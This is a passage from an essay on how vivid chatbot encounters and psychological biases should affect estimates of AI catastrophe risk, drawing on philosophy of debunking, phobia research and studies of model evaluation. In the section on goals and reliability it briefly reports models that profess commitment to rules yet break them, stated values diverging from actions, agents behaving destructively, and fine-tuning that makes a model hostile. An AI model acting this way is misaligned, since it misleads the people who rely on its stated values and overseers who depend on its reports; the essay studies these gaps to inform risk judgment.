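The rule assumes that the later estimate is sensible. Philosophers have debated this assumption under the name of Reflection, a principle proposed by Bas van Fraassen. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs summarises it as the idea that people should treat their future selves as experts. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, most philosophers find the principle implausible, partly because people sometimes know that their later beliefs will rest on misleading evidence. *Diachronic Dutch Books* gives the typical counterexample of a person who suspects they will forget something or reason badly. Van Fraassen (1995) compared his critics' cases to Ulysses, who knew that the sirens' song would ruin his judgment.

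The losing bet therefore shows that one of the two estimates has to change, but not which one. If a scary-smart GPT-6 would cloud people's judgment as the sirens clouded Ulysses's, the calm estimate of 18% could be right and the frightened 50% wrong. Carlsmith calls this a judgment call. He mostly sides with his later self, who will know more about the future because he will have lived through more of it. He also trusts the close-up view on things he thinks a person has to realise as well as believe, as a soldier realises what a casualty is, or a patient who has seen the scans realises what it means to be dying. By the same reasoning, if he meets an advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he should conclude that he had been too afraid.

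These examples are mainly about how bad something is, not how likely it is. By Carlsmith's own account, a journalist may have the accurate casualty count. A soldier who has watched a friend die understands better what 500 deaths would mean, but he doesn't know any better whether there will be 500. An estimate of how likely a catastrophe is resembles the journalist's number more than the soldier's understanding. If using GPT-4 makes extinction feel real, that may be a good reason to care more about preventing it, without being a reason to think it more probable.

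The case for the close-up view is stronger when someone hardly knew what they were estimating. If "superintelligence" had brought almost nothing to mind for Carlsmith, his 5% may have been close to a guess about a word. Using a capable model could then improve his estimate by giving the word a clearer meaning.

### The nervous flyer

Carlsmith offers a counterexample to his own view. Someone with a fear of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply once they are on the plane, but they obviously shouldn't raise it in advance. Research on phobias suggests that distance from the plane improves such a person's judgment less than this example might lead one to hope.

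Mavromoustakos, Clark and Rock (2016), in *Evaluating Perceived Probability of Threat-Relevant Outcomes and Temporal Orientation in Flying Phobia*, surveyed 60 people who were very anxious about flying and 55 who weren't, online rather than during a flight. Participants imagined eight bad events connected with flying, such as a collision five minutes after take-off, and estimated the probability of each. The anxious group's estimates averaged 42.5% and the other group's averaged 13.1%, which is a very large difference. The researchers chose participants by self-reported anxiety, without a clinical diagnosis.

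*Danger expectancies, self-efficacy and insight in spider phobia* (2000) reports a similar result. Fifteen people with spider phobia gave higher estimates of the chance of a bite than a matched group did, even when no spider was near them. Their fear seems to have distorted their judgment even then. Someone who is frightened of AI may therefore not get an accurate estimate of its danger merely by ending the conversation and waiting until morning.

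Mavromoustakos and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which anxious and calm flyers gave similar estimates when asked about things like the number of deaths in airline accidents. Perhaps people can be realistic about planes in general while overestimating the danger to themselves. Nervous flyers can use the safety record of air travel to correct their own fear, but people frightened of AI have no such record.

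Seeing something up close is evidence for a belief if the person would probably have seen something different had the belief been false. A mechanic who finds a crack in an engine has evidence that it may fail. A passenger's fear on boarding is not evidence of a crash, because the cabin looks much the same whether or not an engine is about to fail. A conversation with GPT-4 is evidence of its ability, because a weaker model would have given worse answers. It is much weaker evidence about whether people will be able to control its successors, because the conversation would probably go much the same either way.

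Fear can also change what a person does without changing their explicit estimate of a risk. *Risk as feelings*, by Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, argues that emotional reactions to a risk often differ from people's assessments of it, and that the emotions then often drive behaviour. The paper distinguishes the dread a person feels now from the emotions they expect to feel later. When Carlsmith decided that 5% was too low, he relied on how scared he expected to be. That was a reasonable way to find an inconsistency, but the fear he predicted is evidence of danger only if it would be a response to something dangerous about the machine.

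Making gut feelings match considered beliefs can also do harm. In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a reader of Carlsmith's essay describes coming to feel both his own mortality and the danger from AI. He became depressed and thought less clearly. His views on AI safety improved somewhat, but he didn't think the improvement was worth it. He had a history of obsessive rumination, so his experience may be unusual. Carlsmith treats what people should believe and how they should live with it as separate questions.

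### What people learn by asking their own questions

A conversation with a chatbot can give a person some idea of the model's range, and of whether it can deal with a problem they actually have. They can ask about a lease, a poem and a broken spreadsheet within an hour, follow up when an answer seems evasive, and make up a question that the developers can't have included in training. A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of test questions, and its score is usually an average over all of them.

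Many technical users already judge models by trying their own prompts or tasks. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) calls this "vibe-testing" and reports that 82% of 51 surveyed volunteers, nearly all of them AI experts or other technical people, had done it. In the same survey, 86% said a model had at some point felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Respondents most often thought benchmarks missed how well a model suited their own work and style.

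An experiment in the same paper suggests that this impression has some basis. The researchers rewrote standard coding problems to suit different kinds of user and had other language models judge the answers from each user's point of view. For an imagined beginner, one model won 3% of its comparisons with a rival on the original problems, but 77% on the personalised ones. When the researchers reworded the problems without personalising them, it won 6%. So the better model for a particular person can depend on the questions that person asks. But the result doesn't show that real beginners would agree, because the judges were language models.

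Vibe-testing is flawed evidence about danger because a high opinion of a model may combine a fair assessment of its ability with a liking for its manner. Itzhak and colleagues found that people judge clarity, tone and anthropomorphism as well as correctness.

### From one good answer to the next

A user has to guess from a few of a model's answers how it would do on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses, using questions from 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't change their estimate.

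When people did generalise, they could be badly wrong. People who saw a model answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it then got wrong. Rodney Brooks called this error mistaking performance for competence.

Vafa and colleagues then trained a program to predict people's guesses and compared the predictions with the performance of eight models. If relying on a wrong answer was no worse than passing up a right one, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best. But if a user needed to be 99% sure before relying on an answer, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 worst, by a small margin. Short interactions had made people overconfident about the largest models. The participants saw one answer at a time and the models are now old, so this doesn't show how well people judge a current model after weeks of use.

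The study suggests one way a good first conversation could inflate someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. A person who sees GPT-4 explain a contract might infer that it could also run a company or plan a long deception.

### Goals, reliability and action

A chat is a particularly poor way to learn a model's goals. Suppose a user asks whether it wants power, and it replies that it only wants to help. A harmless model would probably give that answer, but so would a harmful one whose developers had trained it to be polite. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the reply should hardly change the user's opinion.

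*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) compares three models' stated commitment to a rule with their behavior under pressure. All three expressed strong or absolute commitment in every run, then broke the rule in 2.9%, 5.5% and 6.2% of runs. Anyone who asked only about commitment would have passed all three models, although more specific questions might have revealed a difference.

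Careful reasoning in a reply doesn't ensure that a chatbot will follow the values it states. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) used 4,941 scenarios to compare the values that models stated with the dialogue they later wrote. The two often didn't match, even when the models had first reasoned explicitly about their values. The study counted dialogue as action, so it is probably weak evidence of how models behave when they can send emails or run programs.

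*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports the same kind of gap in models that act. A model can correctly predict an opponent's next move in a game but fail to adapt its own play. It can also answer moral dilemmas soundly on a test, yet behave destructively as an agent with conflicting goals. A user who discusses ethics with such a model would think it behaves better than it does.

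The gap can also make people too worried. Sydney described fantasies about hacking in its conversation with Roose, but a model that describes hacking when someone asks about its dark side might never attempt it, or might fail if it did. A short chat also can't establish that a model is reliable, because it will probably miss any rare failure.

To learn how a model behaves as an agent, researchers have to give it tools, a long task and some reason to break the rules, and record what it does. The sceptical forecasters in the 2023 project said such evidence would shift their views.

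## Whether a psychological cause discredits a risk estimate

If a vivid conversation helped to raise someone's catastrophe estimate, the estimate may still be right. But the person may have no good reason for part of the rise, in which case they should lower the estimate by that amount.

### Where a belief came from

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a belief's origin as proof that it is false. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, illustrates it with the speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the speculation is correct, it would be absurd to reject his views on those grounds. A critic has to find something wrong with the reasons Marx gave.

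Every belief has a cause, and some causes are also good reasons. In an example from *You just believe that because* (White 2010), someone thinks Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both explains the belief and supports it. Similarly, a programmer may come to think that GPT-4 can write code because it wrote some for her and the code ran.

Other causes are a problem because they have no connection with the truth, as when a person decides what to believe by tossing a coin. Kahane calls such a process "off track", and argues that nobody can reasonably keep a belief after learning that it came from one. His more realistic examples include vanity, self-interest and a doting mother who would admire her son whatever he did.

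### The stuck thermometer

Suppose a father takes his daughter's temperature and the thermometer reads 39°C. He tries a second, reliable thermometer, which reads 37°C. He now has evidence that she doesn't have a fever.

Suppose instead that he puts the first thermometer in cold water and it still reads 39°C. He has learned that the thermometer is stuck, but nothing about his daughter, who may well have a fever. He has lost one reason to think she does and has to rely on what he already knew, which is that she looks flushed and half her class has flu.

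Philosophers call the reading of 37°C a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the belief is false. The discovery that the thermometer is stuck is an undermining defeater, because it is evidence that the grounds for the belief are unreliable. A psychological explanation of someone's alarm about AI can only be an undermining defeater. A rebutting defeater would have to be evidence about AI, such as the discovery of a reliable method for controlling systems more capable than people.

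### The argument in premises

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because its cause has no connection with whether it is true. Applied to a catastrophe estimate, it runs as follows:

1. The vividness of a conversation, the fluency of the text or the impression of a mind caused the person's estimate to rise.
2. These features would have raised the estimate whether or not the danger was real.
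3. The person has no independent support for the higher estimate.
4. So the higher estimate is unjustified.

Kahane's own version is shorter because his claim about causes also covers independent support. An irrelevant influence discredits a belief only if it excludes any influence that does track the truth. Playing some part in the belief isn't enough. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but that doesn't count against his belief.

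Suppose someone's estimate was 5% before chatting with GPT-4 and 20% afterwards. The argument discredits at most the 15-point increase, because the person already held the 5% estimate.

### Whether a weaker model would have done the same

It is hard to show that a psychological effect such as vividness raised any one person's risk estimate. In experiments, vividness has had a small average effect on attitudes, and ordinary people who used ChatGPT became less worried about AI, so a critic can't assume that vividness caused a large rise. The conversation might only have drawn the person's attention to a danger they already had reason to believe in. Kahane allows the same possibility for Marx's skin disease.

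Whether a psychological process makes someone's risk estimate more accurate depends on which feature of the conversation moved them. Hinton and Bengio were both responding to what the models could do. Hinton was impressed that a model could explain a joke. An earlier model such as GPT-2 would almost certainly have failed, and so would have impressed him less. ChatGPT's failures reassured Bengio before its successes changed his mind.

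The impression that a chatbot has a mind depends much less on its ability. In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, telling GPT-4.5 to play a shy teenager doubled its success at passing for human without making it any more capable. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy with ELIZA, a program that only rearranged her sentences. Someone whose risk estimate rose because a chatbot seemed to be a person might have reacted the same way to a much weaker chatbot.

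A chat with GPT-4 contains little evidence about whether people can control its successors, so even a reaction that tracks GPT-4's ability is only a partial guide to the danger. If the conversation alone made someone think that people would lose control, the critic is right about that part of the rise in their risk estimate.

Bostrom's and Russell's arguments provide independent support, since they are older than ChatGPT and a person can assess them without using it. But Kahane distinguishes whether a belief *is* justified from whether it *could* be. Someone who jumps to 20% without knowing any of the arguments has an unjustified estimate, even if a careful reader would also arrive at 20%.

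### Bengio's reading after the shock

Bengio read more about AI safety after ChatGPT had changed his view of how soon human-level AI would arrive. The order looks suspicious, because people often look for reasons to believe what they already believe. Kahane calls this post hoc justification if they find good reasons and then rely on them, and post hoc rationalization if the influence that produced the belief also determines which reasons they accept.

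One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the reading could have changed the person's mind back. Bengio would presumably have been relieved to find a reliable way of controlling AI agents, but he didn't find one. Worried authors write much of the work on AI safety, so his reading may have been one-sided. But he also heard the case against his view when he debated LeCun and Melanie Mitchell in public that June.

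It also helps to ask why the person had rejected the argument earlier. Bengio had understood Russell's argument before ChatGPT existed, but thought it would matter only in the distant future. He also assumed that human-level AI would be quite different from current methods, which would make it hard to design safety measures in advance. Language models undermined both reasons for waiting. Someone who is rationalizing would be more likely to accept an argument they had previously thought bad.

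The best way to check a risk estimate is to have other people test the reasons behind it. In 2023 Bengio argued that someone could turn an apparently harmless model to malicious purposes with a little extra training, at almost no cost. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a little training on insecure code could make a model hostile. Bengio's state of mind can't have affected that result. But the result supports only one step in the case for danger and doesn't show that anyone will lose control of AI.

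Overall, this looks more like justification than rationalization. The main weakness of the evidence is that most of it comes from Bengio's own account, and people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

### The causes of calm

Confidence that nothing terrible will happen also has psychological causes, and Bengio describes several from his own experience. He had built his career and identity around the idea that his work was good for society, and it was painful to think that it might contribute to something destructive. He thinks people tend to brush such thoughts aside or look for reassuring arguments, and on some days he wishes he could still do so.

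The lack of past examples has a similar effect, since people who judge by memory will underestimate any disaster that has never happened. *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI*, a post on LessWrong, and a discussion of it add motivated reasoning, the habit of accepting arguments for what one would like to be true. (An "x-risk" is an existential risk, and AGI is artificial general intelligence.)

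Some biases could either raise or lower a person's estimate of the risk from AI. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* suggests that people fear AI partly because they overvalue what they already have and dislike uncertainty. But someone attached to the present could just as easily refuse to believe that it will end. Pointing to a bias that could explain either reaction does little to show which one is mistaken.

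Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, sets out when it is reasonable to dismiss an opinion as biased. In one example, borrowed from the philosopher David Christensen, you are at a school music contest and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you disagrees, and you then learn he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably give his opinion less weight, because parents tend to overrate their children. If he is also a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism, you no longer have a good reason to discount his opinion.

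Both sides of the AI debate have someone like Aksel's father. In 2023, LeCun's job at a company investing heavily in AI might have made him too calm, and a recent shock might have made Bengio too worried. Each also had decades of expertise that might offset any bias, but an outsider can't easily tell how much.

Ballantyne also warns against reasoning, "I am right, so my opponent is wrong, so my opponent must be biased." Anyone who reasons like this never has to change their mind, however good their opponents' arguments are. He concludes that good reason to dismiss others as biased is less common than people might like.

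Counting how many experts agree doesn't avoid the problem. Kahane mentions an argument by Tim Mulgan about the experience machine, an imaginary device that could give someone a lifetime of pleasant experiences. Philosophers widely agree that the thought experiment refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates aren't convinced, but few of them become philosophers. Similarly, people who find the case for AI catastrophe compelling are more likely to work on AI safety, while people who find it silly may be happier building AI. Near-agreement within either group is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

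### Why the answer isn't 50%

An estimate of 50% is a strong claim that needs evidence, so it isn't a safe default when both alarm and calm have suspect causes. If someone gave a 50% chance each to AI, a pandemic and an asteroid as the cause of human extinction this century, the total would be 150%, which is impossible because humanity can become extinct only once.

The father with the stuck thermometer uses the rest of his evidence, his daughter's flushed face and the flu at school, to estimate her chance of a fever, rather than defaulting to 50%. If he then finds a second thermometer that is stuck at 37°C, he should ignore both and still base his estimate on that other evidence.

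Two people may also still disagree widely after correcting for bias. Suppose Anna puts the probability of catastrophe at 40% and Ben puts it at 0.1%. They agree that her fear has tripled her odds and that his complacency has cut his to a third. Anna's odds are 2 to 3, and dividing them by three gives 2 to 9, or about 18%. Ben's odds are 1 to 999, and multiplying them by three gives about 0.3%. Anna's corrected estimate is still about 60 times Ben's.

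The evidence that remains after both corrections doesn't depend on anyone's mood. It includes tests of what models do when they have tools and a reason to break the rules, the accuracy of forecasts that can now be checked, and arguments about whether capable systems would pursue dangerous goals. People will still disagree because they weigh this evidence differently, but they can argue about AI rather than each other's feelings.

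### Explaining the fear of AI before and after ChatGPT

The best-known attempt to debunk fear of AI by explaining it psychologically is *Superintelligence*, a talk about Bostrom's book of the same name. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave it in Zagreb in October 2016, before ChatGPT existed, and published it on his website, Idle Words. Boing Boing still recommended it in 2026, in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*

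Cegłowski called belief in superintelligence a religion for people who don't believe in God, citing its promise of an all-powerful being, its four ways of becoming immortal and its urgent need for money. He imagined visitors in funny robes who make an irrefutable case that a UFO is coming. Taking the "inside view" means judging their arguments, while taking the "outside view" means noticing that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concluding that they are a cult.

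He also made arguments that didn't rely on psychology, such as that a trained neural network has no part it could keep adjusting to make itself smarter. That argument now looks weak if, as METR's work suggests, AI is already speeding up AI research. His psychological account also fits 2023 poorly, because the believers he had in mind had reached their views through books and long arguments, years before anyone could chat with GPT-4.

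The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, had a stake in the answer when it published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). The response points out that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. A useful argument should work better against false claims than against true ones. You can insult a clown who says 2 + 2 = 4 as easily as one who says 2 + 2 = 5, but you can derive a contradiction only from 2 + 2 = 5.

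MIRI accepts that appearances are some evidence, but thinks they matter much less once someone has heard the arguments. This is right for people who can judge the arguments, but Cegłowski's point was partly that he couldn't trust himself to do so. As a young man, he would listen to a radio show about UFOs while driving home at night, and arrive convinced that one was about to abduct him. If someone is that easy to persuade, feeling persuaded is weak evidence, and this applies equally when a talk persuades him that there is nothing to fear.

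In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an October 2024 column in the newsletter The Batch, the computer scientist Andrew Ng focuses mainly on incentives. He argues that companies can impress investors by calling their technology dangerous, and that warnings attract attention and praise. People who have made mild warnings may then make stronger ones, partly to stay consistent. These pressures may explain some public statements, but a person can exaggerate a danger to investors without believing in it. Ng says that motives are hard to guess and that arguments about the substance matter most.

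*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post from 2025, suggests that some people's dread of AI may come from trauma in infancy. The post acknowledges that the danger may be real and that the theory is hard to disprove. It proposes that the community reconsider its focus on doom if the situation feels much the same in 2028. Commenters objected that many people who expect powerful AI fairly soon think it is more likely to arrive in the 2030s. Someone who sees a 3% chance of catastrophe before 2028 should hardly change their mind if none occurs by then. Another commenter saw no reason to single out trauma, even if the predictions turned out to be distorted.

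In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor argues that people have wanted apocalyptic stories since the First World War, and that writers meet the demand with vivid scenarios and weak arguments about timing. In 1932, the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Later generations made similar predictions about nuclear fallout, overpopulation and pollution. But Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction needs to be judged on its merits.

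*Memetic Judo #1* calls this kind of argument valid but weak, which seems fair. Suppose five earlier warnings each had an independent 10% chance of coming true. The chance that none would come true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Five failed warnings are therefore good evidence against people who were certain of disaster, but not against people who said 10%. The record of past warnings also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

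Some critics assume that a risk estimate is wrong before explaining why people believe it. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, says of the threat to humanity, "This is nonsense with no basis in fact, so why do people say it?" The writer C. S. Lewis called this "Bulverism", after an imaginary man who explained why his opponents were wrong without first showing that they were. The commentary later lists failed predictions, such as a 1964 claim that the world had entered an age of famine, but these are evidence about forecasters rather than about AI.

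### How much to revise

A person who learns that vividness influenced their risk estimate should try to separate what they learned from how the conversation felt. They could list the facts they learned and ask how much their estimate would have changed if someone they trusted had reported the same facts plainly.

The person who went from 5% to 20% raised their estimated odds of catastrophe from 1:19 to 1:4, nearly a fivefold increase. Suppose they decide that a plain report would only have doubled the odds, by showing them that human-level AI was closer than they thought. That would give odds of 2:19, or about 9.5%. If they think the whole rise is as likely to be justified as the doubling, they could settle halfway between 9.5% and 20%, at about 15%.

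If the conversation only prompted someone to read Russell, they needn't lower their risk estimate to correct for vividness, and the estimate should depend on how good they find Russell's arguments. Anyone who does correct for vividness should be careful not to correct too much, as Oppenheimer's students seem to have done when they corrected for a faint printout.

Someone who can't name anything they learned from the conversation should normally go back to 5%. The exception is someone who said 5% only because they couldn't picture a capable machine. Their old estimate was no better founded than the new one, so they need to work out a third estimate from the arguments.
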